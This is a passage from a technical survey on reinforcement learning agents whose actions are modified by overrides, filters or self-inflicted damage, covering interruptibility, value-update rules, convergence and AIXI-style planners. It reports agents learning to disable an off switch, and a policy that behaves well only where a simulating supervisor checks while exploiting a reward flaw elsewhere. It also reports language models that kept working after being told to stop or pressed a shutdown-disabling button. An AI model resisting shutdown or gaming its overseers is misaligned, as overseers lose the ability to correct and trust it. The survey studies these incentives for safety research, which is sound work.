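Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether policy-search methods could be made safely interruptible. These methods try out a policy, measure how much reward it collects, and change it to collect more, rather than comparing the values of actions. Any reward lost to interruptions therefore lowers the policy's score. In the two-state example, with θ at 0.5 or more, the policy that always takes A scores less than 1.75 and the one that takes B in state 1 scores 1.8, so the search will settle on B.

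Langlois and Everitt (2021) confirm this in general in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They prove that a method that simply maximizes total reward finds the best policy for the world with the overrides in it, so it has an incentive to avoid interruptions, or to disable the button if it can.

Developers train language models with related methods, which adjust the model directly toward outputs that earn more reward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews tests from 2025, and *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2026. In both sets of tests, most models usually stopped when clearly told to stop, but some carried on with their task.

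## What decides whether an agent accounts for changes to its own actions?

An operator's override button, a damaged motor, or an injury the agent brings on itself can make an agent do something other than what it chose. People want the agent to accept the override and avoid the injury, but most learning methods treat the two alike.

### A drink on the way to the gold

Leike and colleagues built a gridworld in which an agent can damage its own ability to act. The agent earns 50 for reaching a gold coin and loses 1 on every step. Stepping onto a flask of whisky on the way earns 5, but from then on the agent acts at random 90% of the time, up from 20%. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky. The designers want the agent to walk around the flask.

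Rainbow, with its Q-learning update, drank the whisky and earned less reward because of it. When Leike and colleagues replaced that update with SARSA's, the agent learned to avoid the whisky. This is better evidence than the comparisons between Rainbow and A2C in the previous sections, because these two agents differed only in the update rule.

A simplified corridor of six squares, with the agent at one end and the gold at the other, shows how large the Q-learner's error can be. As it passes the second square, the agent can drink from a flask or leave it. Sideways moves hit a wall and waste a step. There is no discounting, and the agent makes no random moves while sober, so leaving the flask is worth 50 − 5 = 45. Q-learning calculates both values as if the agent will make five good moves, so it values drinking at 50.

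But a drunk agent that tries to go forward does so with probability 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325, and goes backward with probability 0.225. It needs about 28 steps on average to cover the last four squares, so drinking is worth only about 55 − 29 = 26.

Leike and colleagues had to switch off multi-step returns, a standard feature of Rainbow, to get this result. With multi-step returns, the agent adds up the actual rewards of several steps before it uses an estimate for the rest. They report that with three-step returns the agent "will quickly learn to avoid the whisky". The target for drinking then includes the results of two moves that the agent made while drunk. In the corridor, three-step returns lower the Q-learner's estimate for drinking from 50 to about 44, just below the 45 for leaving the flask.

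### Separating the chosen action from the executed one

Langlois and Everitt study such cases with a model they call the Modified-Action Markov Decision Process. It adds one function to an ordinary decision process. P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the resulting probabilities of executed actions the empirical policy. In the whisky gridworld, with its four actions, the function for a drunk agent is:

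```
P_A(a | π, s) = 0.1 · π(a | s) + 0.9 · 1/4
```

The same model covers the operator's button, a safety rule that removes forbidden actions and rescales the probabilities of the others, a faulty motor, and a neural network that loses precision when its designers compress it for cheaper hardware. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, and not only on what the policy does in the current state, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's network and lets the agent act only if the network passes.

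The rewards and the transition probabilities still depend only on the executed action.

### What four methods optimize

Black-box search, a form of policy search, finds the best policy for the world with the overrides in it. It therefore accounts for every effect of the overrides, including that a different policy may trigger fewer of them.

Q-learning solves the Bellman optimality equation. P_A does not appear in that equation, because the agent records the executed action, and the reward and next state depend only on that action, so the solution is still Q∗. Langlois and Everitt's proof covers any modification, including those that depend on the policy, so it extends the interruptibility theorem for Q-learning. Like that theorem, it requires the agent to keep executing every action in every state. An ε-greedy policy can't guarantee this, because the modification may block some actions completely.

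SARSA uses the next action, but when something can change the agent's actions, there are two candidates for it:

```
Virtual SARSA     target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′),   a′ drawn from π(· | s′)
Empirical SARSA   target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′),   a′ drawn from P_A(· | π, s′)
```

Virtual SARSA uses the action the policy would have picked, as Safe-SARSA did in the previous section. Its update again does not depend on P_A, and its values converge to Q∗ as the policy becomes greedy.

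Empirical SARSA updates its values using the action the agent actually executes. For a given policy, Q(s, a) is the true average return if the agent executes a now and something keeps modifying its actions afterwards. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value, so it accounts for modifications at every later step but assumes that the action it chooses now will be executed. Langlois and Everitt prove that Empirical SARSA converges if its equations have a solution, but a solution doesn't always exist.

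| Method | Counts changes to the present action | Counts changes to later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual SARSA | No | No |
| Empirical SARSA | No | Yes |
| Black-box search | Yes | Yes |

These differences determine how an agent may try to avoid modification. Empirical SARSA and black-box search can both steer toward states where overrides are rarer, for example by going to a button that disables the off switch, which Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial state incentive. Only black-box search also has an adversarial policy incentive, an incentive to choose a policy that itself triggers fewer overrides. Q-learning and Virtual SARSA have neither incentive.

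A small test isolates the failure to account for changes at the present step. The agent makes one decision among three actions, which earn 1, 0 and −1. The environment inverts the agent's preferences, so the more probability the agent gives an action, the less likely that action is to be executed. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, a method that raises the probability of actions that led to high reward. The table gives the probabilities each method learned to assign and the average reward.

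| Method | Action worth 1 | Action worth 0 | Action worth −1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual SARSA, Empirical SARSA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Black-box search | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 | −0.54 |

The first three methods correctly learn that the first action is worth the most, and they always choose it. The environment then executes it only about 2% of the time. An agent that chose at random would do better, averaging 0.

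REINFORCE is also a policy-search method, but it did worst. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behavior to future work. Without one, the results for black-box search are weak evidence about gradient methods like those developers use to train language models.

### Does the on-policy label predict the response?

Leike and colleagues attributed their results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. In their account, on-policy methods adapt to the flaws of their own policy, while off-policy methods learn the best policy as if the agent could follow it.

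Langlois and Everitt argue that the on-policy or off-policy label is "not predictive" of whether an agent accounts for changes to its own actions. They count both Virtual SARSA and Empirical SARSA as on-policy, because each learns about the agent's current policy. Yet Virtual SARSA ends up with the same values as Q-learning, which is off-policy, and Empirical SARSA does not.

Under a strict definition, Virtual SARSA, like Safe-SARSA, stops being on-policy as soon as something changes the agent's actions. The on-policy label then separates the two versions of SARSA, but it still doesn't separate Empirical SARSA from black-box search. These last two both learn from what the current policy actually does, but they gave opposite answers in the three-action test.

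The on-policy/off-policy label is also too coarse to predict what Rainbow does. Rainbow drank the whisky with one-step returns but not with three-step returns, although its target used the maximum in both cases. Predicting how an agent will respond requires knowing which actions its target includes and whether the agent compares actions as chosen or as executed.

### A supervisor who simulates the agent

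Langlois and Everitt designed their main experiment around a supervisor who checks an agent by simulating it. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. With probability 0.1, it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function:

| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

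Whenever the agent enters the real task, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort. The override in the real task therefore depends on the agent's policy in a different state, the simulation.

Each method was trained 100 times for 10 million steps and produced the same policy every time. The average rewards below follow from the table of rewards and the 10% chance of ending up in the other task.

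| Method | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Black-box search | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Always choosing reality and completing the task would earn 1.8. Q-learning and both versions of SARSA started with this policy because of how the program broke ties between equal estimates, but all three then learned policies that earned less. Q-learning and Virtual SARSA learned that exploiting the flaw in reality is worth 3 when it happens, and they kept choosing it even though the supervisor stopped them every time.

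Empirical SARSA also learned to prefer exploiting the flaw in reality. But its forecast for entering the real task used the action the agent executed there, which was always an abort. It therefore valued choosing reality at −2.6 and choosing the simulation at 0.6. Its estimates never reflected the link between the aborts and the agent's own behavior in the simulation, because that link runs through the policy and not through any state the agent visits.

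The black-box search earned the most reward. Its policy behaved well where the supervisor looked and exploited the flaw in the reward elsewhere. Q-learning and Virtual SARSA earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

### The off switch or the whisky

The other two experiments used Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, with the four methods from the simulation test. In the off-switch gridworld, a robot can press a button to prevent interruptions on its way to the goal. Langlois and Everitt shrank the whisky gridworld from 6 × 3 squares to 4 × 2 to make learning easier. Because random moves do less harm on a small grid, they biased the drunk agent's moves away from the gold. After drinking, an agent that tries to go right does so with probability 0.19 and goes left with probability 0.36.

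| Method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | No | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Yes | No |
| Black-box search | Yes | No |

In both gridworlds, something replaces the agent's action after it enters a certain square. Every method gets one task right and the other wrong, because it either includes these replacements in its forecast in both tasks or leaves them out in both. The agent can't learn from its data that the replacements come from an operator with good reasons in one task and from whisky in the other.

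The pattern matches the theory, though the off-switch results are less stable than they appear in the table. Learning in the off-switch gridworld was so slow that Langlois and Everitt used a fixed step size, which their convergence proofs don't allow. Individual runs of Virtual SARSA then switched back and forth between strategies, and its average rate of disabling the switch rose near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to unstable training.

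### Assigning each change to the agent or to the world

A Q-learning agent can get both tasks right if the designer chooses which action the agent records for each kind of change. The agent plans for a change only if it records the action it chose, as with the exploratory mistakes and interruptions in the earlier sections.

The designer should therefore have the agent record the executed action at the off switch and the chosen action after the whisky. A drunk Q-learner in the corridor then learns that choosing "forward" moves it forward only 32.5% of the time. Its value estimate for drinking falls to 26, so it avoids the flask.

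A robot with a worn motor usually has access only to the command it sent, so it records that command by default, and its Q-learning forecast includes the wear without any special design. An operator's override passes through the control software, which can record either the robot's chosen action or the operator's.

Whether an agent should account for a change to its actions depends partly on how long the change will last. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who keeps an autonomous car on the road during training but won't be there afterwards. The car shouldn't learn to rely on the supervisor, so its forecast should leave out the overrides. But an agent should account for a permanent safety filter, because otherwise it will keep planning routes that the filter blocks.

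### Recording choices in safe reinforcement learning

Designers of safety filters face the same decision, although they usually discuss it as a question of learning efficiency. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own benchmark tests, lists four options for the steps on which a filter replaces an action:

- Record the action the agent proposed.
- Record the proposed action and add a penalty to the reward.
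- Record the action the agent executed.
- Record both the executed action and the proposed one with its penalty.

The survey suggests that on-policy learners should do better with the proposed action, because it came from their current policy, and that executed actions may suit off-policy learners better. But when a Q-learning agent learns from executed actions, its forecast doesn't account for the filter. It also never records the actions that the filter always blocks, so its estimates for them stay at their initial values and it may keep proposing them. For filters that list the allowed actions in advance, the survey describes a remedy, which is to take the maximum in the target over only those actions.

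*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. A designer can treat such a filter as part of the environment and learn the values of proposed actions, or treat it as part of the policy and learn the values of executed ones. The paper proves that the optimal state values are the same in both cases. This doesn't conflict with the off-switch and whisky results, because both versions account for the filter in their value estimates. When the filter is part of the policy, the learning target passes the next action through it too. The trade-off arises only when the target leaves out the change to the agent's actions.

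The two versions can still learn differently. Many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action and therefore the same reward, so the agent can't tell which proposal was closer to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues found that this did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. With suitable corrections, though, the version with the filter in the policy matched or outperformed the other.

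### Teaching an agent to avoid interventions

Some roboticists want the agent to avoid interventions, because a human's decision to step in may be the only sign of what the robot should do. They give the agent a reward of −1 for each intervention and 0 otherwise, deliberately making the human part of the task.

An agent can learn a task by learning to avoid interventions if the interventions provide enough information about the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes two extremes. If a supervisor steps in whenever the agent departs from the best policy, only the best policy avoids every intervention. If the supervisor prevents just one bad action in one state, many useless policies avoid interventions too. In one of the paper's experiments, the supervisor stopped a simulated lander whenever it descended too fast near the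 ground. An agent that learned only to avoid interventions stayed away from the ground and never landed.

To fix this, they start from an earlier policy that already performs the task to some degree, and penalize the agent for departing from it. The lander then completed its landing. They also prove that, with this kind of penalty, the rate of interventions never gets worse than under the earlier policy.

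### When the designer can't assign the change to the world

Recording the chosen action makes a change to that action part of the environment only if the change depends solely on the current state and what the policy does there. The whisky meets this condition because a drunk agent's chances of moving forward or backward don't depend on what it would do in other states.

A supervisor who simulates the agent doesn't fit a decision process, which needs fixed probabilities for what follows each action in each state. Suppose the agent recorded its choice to exploit the flaw in the real task. The reward for that choice would be 3 while the policy behaves well in the simulation and −3 while it doesn't, so the probabilities would shift whenever the agent changed its plans for a state it isn't in. The same difficulty arises for a supervisor who reads the agent's network before approving an action.

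In such cases the designer can still choose between a method that ignores the supervision and one that plans around it, but can't make that choice by changing what the agent records. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent with a learned filter on its actions found inputs that the filter misclassified.

### A separate signal for danger

A designer can also tell the agent directly which changes to avoid. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tried this with language models on versions of both gridworlds. The model planned a whole route at once and, after every three attempts, rewrote its own instructions based on the results. Its neural network didn't change.

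When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw only its rewards, it learned to walk around the whisky, which harms the agent that drinks it. A version with fixed instructions drank the whisky every time. Both versions pressed the button that disables the off switch. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a warning after each dangerous step as well as its rewards, it avoided both the whisky and the button.

Gallego decided in advance how the agent should treat each change by having the warning appear exactly when the agent drank or stepped on the button. A designer makes the same kind of decision by choosing which action to record. Each result also rests on only three runs, and Gemini 3 Flash, the other model tested, usually left the button alone with or without warnings.

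Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models on the same kind of gridworlds without any training, letting them choose one step at a time. In the whisky gridworld, all four scored between 43.8 and 47.9, close to the estimated maximum of about 45. The scores alone don't show that the models avoided the whisky, because the highest is above the 44 earned by going around the flask in Gallego's version.

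Results on the off switch were mixed. The written reasoning of Qwen3-235B-Thinking shows that it mistook the interruption square for an item to collect. It walked onto the square on purpose and, after the shutdown, concluded that it had picked the item up, so its good score on the hidden measure of safety may not mean that it accepted interruptions.

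## What if the assumed future self keeps changing or cannot exist?

The convergence results in the earlier sections apply to agents that keep a separate estimate for every action in every state. Most practical problems have too many states for that, so the agent computes its estimates from a smaller set of adjustable numbers, called weights. An update for one state then also changes the estimates for others. The simplest version, linear function approximation, describes each state and action by a list of features and estimates the value as a weighted sum of them. Neural networks use more complicated formulas.

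SARSA predicts the results of a policy that depends on those predictions, so updating them can change the policy. This can cause problems even when the values are stored in a table. Q-learning predicts the results of the best possible behavior, which may require a policy that no setting of the function approximator's weights can produce.

### Chattering

In a 1996 report, Geoffrey Gordon gave an example in which SARSA keeps switching between two policies. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) write out the updates for this example in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*. The agent chooses between an upper and a lower route, each two steps long. The first step earns no reward, and the second earns 2 on the upper route and 1 on the lower one, without discounting. The approximation gives both midpoints the same value estimate.

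The estimates for both routes therefore move toward the same number, which depends on how often the agent has recently taken each route. That number is about 1.9 if the agent takes the upper route 90% of the time and about 1.1 if it takes the lower route 90% of the time. The agent can't tell from either number which route is better.

Suppose the agent prefers the upper route and then explores the lower one once. With a step size of 0.1, the estimates change as follows:

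| Trip | Route taken | Upper | Lower | Shared midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.900 | 1.880 | 1.900 |
| 1 | Lower (exploring) | 1.900 | 1.882 | 1.810 |
| 2 | Upper | 1.891 | 1.882 | 1.829 |
| 3 | Upper | 1.885 | 1.882 | 1.846 |
| 4 | Upper | 1.881 | 1.882 | 1.861 |
| 5 | Lower | 1.881 | 1.880 | 1.775 |
| 6 | Upper | 1.870 | 1.880 | 1.798 |

The exploratory trip lowers the shared estimate. Each later trip by the upper route pulls that route's estimate down toward the shared one, while the lower route's estimate stays the same. After trip 4 the lower route looks better, so the agent takes it, and after trip 5 it switches back. When the shared estimate is above the estimates for both routes, the estimate for the route the agent is taking rises faster instead, so the agent keeps preferring that route, even if it is the lower one.

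Gordon later proved, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000), that SARSA with linear approximation can oscillate but can't diverge. The proof covers a version that changes its policy only between trips. During each trip, SARSA estimates the value of a fixed policy, and its updates pull the weights toward a point that depends on that policy. There are only finitely many ε-greedy policies, so all these points lie in a bounded region and the weights can't grow without limit. Gordon admits that the bound is too loose to show that the estimates are useful.

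Gopalan and Thoppe generalize this by dividing the possible weights into regions, one for each greedy policy. If the updates under a fixed policy would lead to a point inside that policy's region, the weights can settle there. If the updates on both sides of a border push the weights across it, they slide along the border while the policy keeps switching.

It is less clear whether smaller and smaller steps stop the chattering. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) reports that early experiments found chattering even with a shrinking step size. Gopalan and Thoppe conjecture that, with shrinking steps, the three estimates in Gordon's example settle on one common value, which can be anything from about 1.1 to 1.9 if the agent explores on one trip in ten. The policy might still flip, because the two routes end up tied. *Convergent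 Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2025) used a smoother policy in its experiments, and the chattering disappeared after some time.

### Two accurate forecasts of one agent

A softmax policy, also called Boltzmann exploration, avoids sudden switches by making the probability of each action proportional to exp(β · Q), where β sets how strongly the agent favors higher estimates. But the agent can then have more than one accurate forecast of its own behavior.

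Suppose an agent earns 1 for each round of a game that it plays and 0 for quitting, which ends the game. With γ = 0.98 and β = 0.2, the value of playing must satisfy two equations at once:

```
Q(play) = 1 + 0.98 · p · Q(play)
p       = exp(0.2 · Q(play)) / (exp(0.2 · Q(play)) + 1)
```

Here p is the probability that the agent plays in the next round. The equations have three solutions:

| Value of playing | Chance of playing each round | If the estimate is slightly off |
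|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 63% | It returns |
| 15 | 95% | It moves away |
| 49.9 | 99.995% | It returns |

An agent that values playing at 2.6 often quits, and because it often quits, playing is worth only 2.6. An agent that values playing at 49.9 almost never quits, so its forecast is also correct. On average, SARSA's updates move an estimate that starts below 15 toward 2.6 and one that starts above 15 toward 49.9. Q-learning's only solution is 50, because its forecast doesn't depend on how often the agent quits.

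*An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) gives the first known example with two such solutions. It has one state with two actions, plus a final state, with γ = 0.98 and β = 16.55. SARSA's estimates never became stable because its noisy updates moved them back and forth between the two solutions. The agent stores both action values in a table, so no approximation is involved.

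The cause is that the Boltzmann average, as mentioned earlier, is not a non-expansion, so a small change in the estimates can change it by more. Asadi and Littman propose replacing it with an average they call mellowmax:

```
mellowmax(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/ω) · ln( (1/n) · Σᵢ exp(ω · xᵢ) )
```

Mellowmax is the weighted formula from the section on safe exploration, with equal weights for all actions. It is close to the maximum when ω is large and close to the plain average when ω is near 0. The agent still uses a softmax policy, but it chooses β separately in each state so that the policy's expected value equals the mellowmax. SARSA then has a single solution and converges to it.

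### An override that leaves no consistent forecast

An agent can also have no accurate forecast at all. As the section on modified actions mentioned, the equations for Empirical SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent really executes, don't always have a solution. Langlois and Everitt prove this with one state and three actions, with γ = 0.9:

- Action 1 earns 2 and ends the trip.
- Action 2 earns −2 and ends the trip.
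- Action 3 earns 1 and leaves the agent where it is.

If the policy picks action 3 with certainty, an override replaces it with action 2. Otherwise nothing interferes.

A greedy agent would never pick action 2, so suppose it picks action 3 with probability q and action 1 the rest of the time. If q is below 1, the value of action 3 is:

```
Q(3) = 1 + 0.9 · [ (1 − q) · 2 + q · Q(3) ]  =  2 + 0.8 / (1 − 0.9q)
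```

This is at least 2.8, more than the 2 for action 1, so a greedy agent should pick action 3 with certainty. But then the override applies on every later step, and action 3 is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. Now action 1 is better, so the agent should never pick action 3. The override then disappears, so each forecast leads to behavior that makes it false.

No policy has the highest return, so searching directly for one doesn't solve the problem. The return rises toward 10 as q approaches 1 but drops to −2 at q = 1. An agent that keeps exploring avoids the contradiction because it never picks any action with certainty. With ε = 0.1, it would settle on action 3 and correctly value it at 6.25.

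### A best self that the network can't produce

Q-learning's forecast doesn't depend on the current policy, so it avoids this circularity. But it assumes that the agent can take the best action at every later step, and there may be no setting of the weights that produces all of those actions.

Suppose two junctions look identical to an agent, so it must make the same turn at both. Turning right at the first junction earns 3 and ends the trip. Turning left leads to the second junction, where right earns 10 and left earns 0. An agent that doesn't randomize can earn 3 by always turning right or 0 by always turning left. Yet Q-learning's update for turning left at the first junction uses the highest estimate at the second, the one for turning right, even though this agent can't turn left and then right.

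Q-learning's updates can assume a combination of future choices that no policy the network can represent would make. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier named this problem delusional bias in 2018. *ConQUR* (2020) retells their example, in which the best policy would take action 2 in every state, but no setting of the weights produces it. The best policy that the weights can produce is worth 0.5, but Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration ends up with one worth 0.3. Weights that make action 2 the preferred choice in one state, as the 0.5 policy requires, also raise its estimate in another state. More data doesn't fix this, because the updates would still assume choices that can't be made together. Lu and colleagues' remedy is to record which earlier choices each estimate relies on, and to combine only choices that a single policy the network can represent could make.

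Q-learning can also go wrong when the weights can represent the optimal values, Q∗, exactly. Gopalan and Thoppe tested a variant of DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning, on a problem with two states and two actions, replacing the network with a linear function that could represent Q∗. They ran it three times from the same weights, which were close to the optimal policy. One run found that policy, another settled on a worse one, and the third kept switching between two worse ones. On a second problem, their analysis shows that Q-learning always ends up with the worst of the four deterministic policies.

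### Why the imagined best self looks too good

Q-learning's maximum favors estimates that are too high by chance. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be +1 or −1. The higher estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so the maximum averages 0.5.

The error arises because Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the best next action and to value it. Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, separates these two jobs. It keeps two tables, A and B, and updates one of them, chosen at random, after each step. The update for A uses A to choose the action and B to value it:

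```
Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · Q_B(s′, b*) − Q_A(s, a) ],   b* = the action with the highest Q_A(s′, b)
```

If A overrates an action by chance, B probably doesn't. In the example with two worthless actions, B's estimate for the action that A picks is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so it averages 0. When the actions differ in value, however, double Q-learning tends to underestimate the best action's value, because A sometimes picks a worse action.

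Murphy compares Q-learning and double Q-learning on a small task that also appears in Sutton and Barto's textbook. Going right ends the trip with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a state with many actions, each with a random reward that has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so going left is slightly worse. But if there are ten actions and the agent has tried each once, the highest reward it has seen there averages about 1.4. Q-learning therefore goes left far too often at first, while double Q-learning largely avoids the mistake.

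Double DQN, the baseline in the Atari tests described earlier, applies the idea to neural networks. It chooses the next action with the current network and estimates that action's value with an older copy, called the target network. Because the two networks share much of their training, they also share some errors, so the bias shrinks but doesn't disappear. Song, Parr and Carin (2018) found in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* that replacing the maximum in the training target with a softmax average also reduces overestimation.

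### Estimates that grow without limit

Off-policy learning can fail in worse ways than overestimating values. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows this with an example that has two states and one action. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads to itself. The discount factor is 0.99, and every reward is 0, so both states are worth 0.

Suppose the agent has a single weight, w, and estimates the value of state 1 as w and of state 2 as 2w. The correct weight is 0. With a step size of 0.1 and w = 1, an update in state 1 has a target of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so it raises w to 1.098. That also raises the estimate for state 2, which raises the next target. After 100 updates in state 1, w is about 11,500.

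An update in state 2 lowers w by only 0.4%, so it takes more than 23 of them to undo one update in state 1. An agent that learns from its own path passes through state 1 once and then stays in state 2, so w shrinks to 0. If it instead learns from a log in which half the steps start in state 1, w grows forever.

Leemon Baird published the best-known example of this kind in 1995. In the version in Sutton and Barto's textbook, there are seven states and every reward is again 0. The target policy always goes to the seventh state. The behavior policy goes there one time in seven and otherwise picks one of the other six at random. The estimates for all seven states share a weight, which counts twice as much in the seventh. Updates in the first six states raise this weight to bring their estimates closer to the seventh state's, but that raises the seventh state's estimate even more. The agent visits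 the seventh state too rarely to bring its estimate back down, so the weights grow without limit, however small the step size.

Both examples combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. Storing values in a table, learning from actual outcomes instead of estimates, or using on-policy data would each remove one of the three. An on-policy agent regularly visits the states its forecast relies on, so it keeps correcting its estimates there, while an off-policy agent can rely heavily on estimates for states it rarely visits.

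### What researchers have proved so far

For SARSA with linear approximation, the general guarantee is still convergence to a bounded region. In *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Melo and colleagues (2008) proved convergence to a single point, but only for policies that change little when the estimates change. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a policy may hardly differ from choosing at random, at least when the algorithm also limits the size of the weights. With an ε-greedy policy, a tiny change in the estimates can reverse the agent's preference, and there may be no point to which SARSA could converge.

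Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers smooth policies, however sharply they react to changes in the weights. Unlike Gordon's proof, it lets the policy change at every step, and it shows how fast the weights approach the region. It requires the algorithm to pull the weights back whenever they exceed a set size. The region is much smaller than this limit if the rewards are not too large. In its review of earlier results, *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026) still lists chattering as a possible outcome with ε-greedy exploration.

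*Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) builds on a 2024 result by Sean Meyn to prove that the weights in linear Q-learning approach a bounded set, with no change to the learning rule. The behavior policy must be a softmax policy with a little random exploration, and its β must shrink as the weights grow, so that large weights don't make the agent react more sharply. This doesn't contradict Baird's example, where the behavior policy is fixed and ignores the estimates. The proof requires little exploration and a strong preference for high estimates, which makes learning nearly on-policy by keeping the agent's behavior close to the greedy policy that Q-learning evaluates.

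Convergence to a bounded set is still much weaker than convergence to the optimal values, which Liu, Xie and Zhang prove only when the values are stored in a table. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) says the behavior of Q-learning with function approximation is not yet fully understood. It also reports a provably stable variant that uses a target network and caps the estimates.

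Some of the newest guarantees of stable learning in neural networks depend on the network's design. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) shows that off-policy learning can be stable if the network rescales its internal signals to a standard size (layer normalization) and training penalizes large weights. In Murphy's summary, the last layer's weights must stay bounded, the layer before it must be wide enough to represent the true values, and the input to the final part of the network must be limited in size.

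*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that DQN's estimates converge to the true values as the store of past experience grows. The proof's main assumption is that the network can represent those values exactly. That assumption alone can't guarantee this convergence for every DQN-like method, because Gopalan and Thoppe's linear version also met it, and two of its three runs ended with a worse policy than the one they started with.

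## Can an ideal planner predict its future choices instead of optimizing them?

The agents in the earlier sections learn values from experience. An agent can also plan by using a model of the world to calculate what each action would lead to. To do this, it has to assume something about its own later actions. It can search for the best action at every future step, or it can predict which action it will actually take. Theorists have compared these approaches for ideal agents with unlimited computing power.

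### AIXI's maximum at every step

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical model of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls it the "gold standard" for practical AI programs to aim at. In each cycle k, AIXI takes an action a_k and receives a percept e_k, which consists of an observation and a reward r_k. It treats the environment as an unknown computer program and considers every program that fits its experience so far. Shorter programs get more weight, and each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then chooses its action with this formula, where m is the last cycle:

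```
a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{e_k}  max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{e_{k+1}}  …  max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m}  (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ_q 2^(−length of q)
```

The last sum covers every program q that would output the percepts e_1 to e_m given the actions a_1 to a_m. The other sums average over what the agent may see, and each "max" stands for one of its later decisions. AIXI therefore values its present action by assuming that it will choose the best action at every later step.

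"Best" here means best given what AIXI will know by then, because each later maximum is taken separately for each sequence of percepts that could come before it. Suppose AIXI doesn't know which of two doors leads to a parcel. It can plan to read a sign and then open the right door, without knowing yet which door that will be.

This idealized forecast is also realistic for AIXI. AIXI makes no exploratory mistakes, and at the next step it will do the same calculation with the same goal, so it will carry out the plan its forecast assumes. But no computer can run AIXI. A real planner searches only some of the possible futures, so if it uses the maximum everywhere, its forecast may assume better choices than it will make.

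### Self-AIXI

AIXI also wastes computation, because it searches the whole future again at every step. Game-playing programs such as DeepMind's MuZero avoid some of this by training a neural network to predict the moves that their search selects. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea to its limit with Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its later actions instead of searching over them.

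Self-AIXI has beliefs about its environment, whose predictions are written ξ (xi), and beliefs about its own policy. It starts with a list of possible policies and a weight for each. After every action, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the policy gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The weighted average of the policies, ζ (zeta), is its forecast of its own behavior.

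Here are the two agents' action values with discount factor γ. The history h is everything that has happened so far, and h′ is h followed by the action a and the percept e.

```
AIXI       Q*(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) · [ r + γ · max_a′ Q*(h′, a′) ]
Self-AIXI  Qζ(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) · [ r + γ · Σ_a′ ζ(a′ | h′) · Qζ(h′, a′) ]
```

The two agents' value equations differ only in the term that follows γ, as the two Bellman equations do. Each agent takes the action with the highest value, so Self-AIXI maximizes over its present action and predicts its later ones. Catt and colleagues point out that its values are on-policy.

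For the delivery robot, entering the workshop is worth 8 − 27p, where p is the probability that it turns into the glassware, and taking the corridor is worth 6. Suppose the robot considers two policies for itself. The careful one always drives forward in the workshop, and the clumsy one turns half the time. If the clumsy policy has a weight of 10%, then p is 0.05 and entering is worth 6.65, so the robot goes in. Once inside, it drives forward, because that is worth 10 and turning is worth −20. This lowers the clumsy policy's weight to about 5% and raises the value of entering to 7.29. The value climbs toward 8 with every trip.

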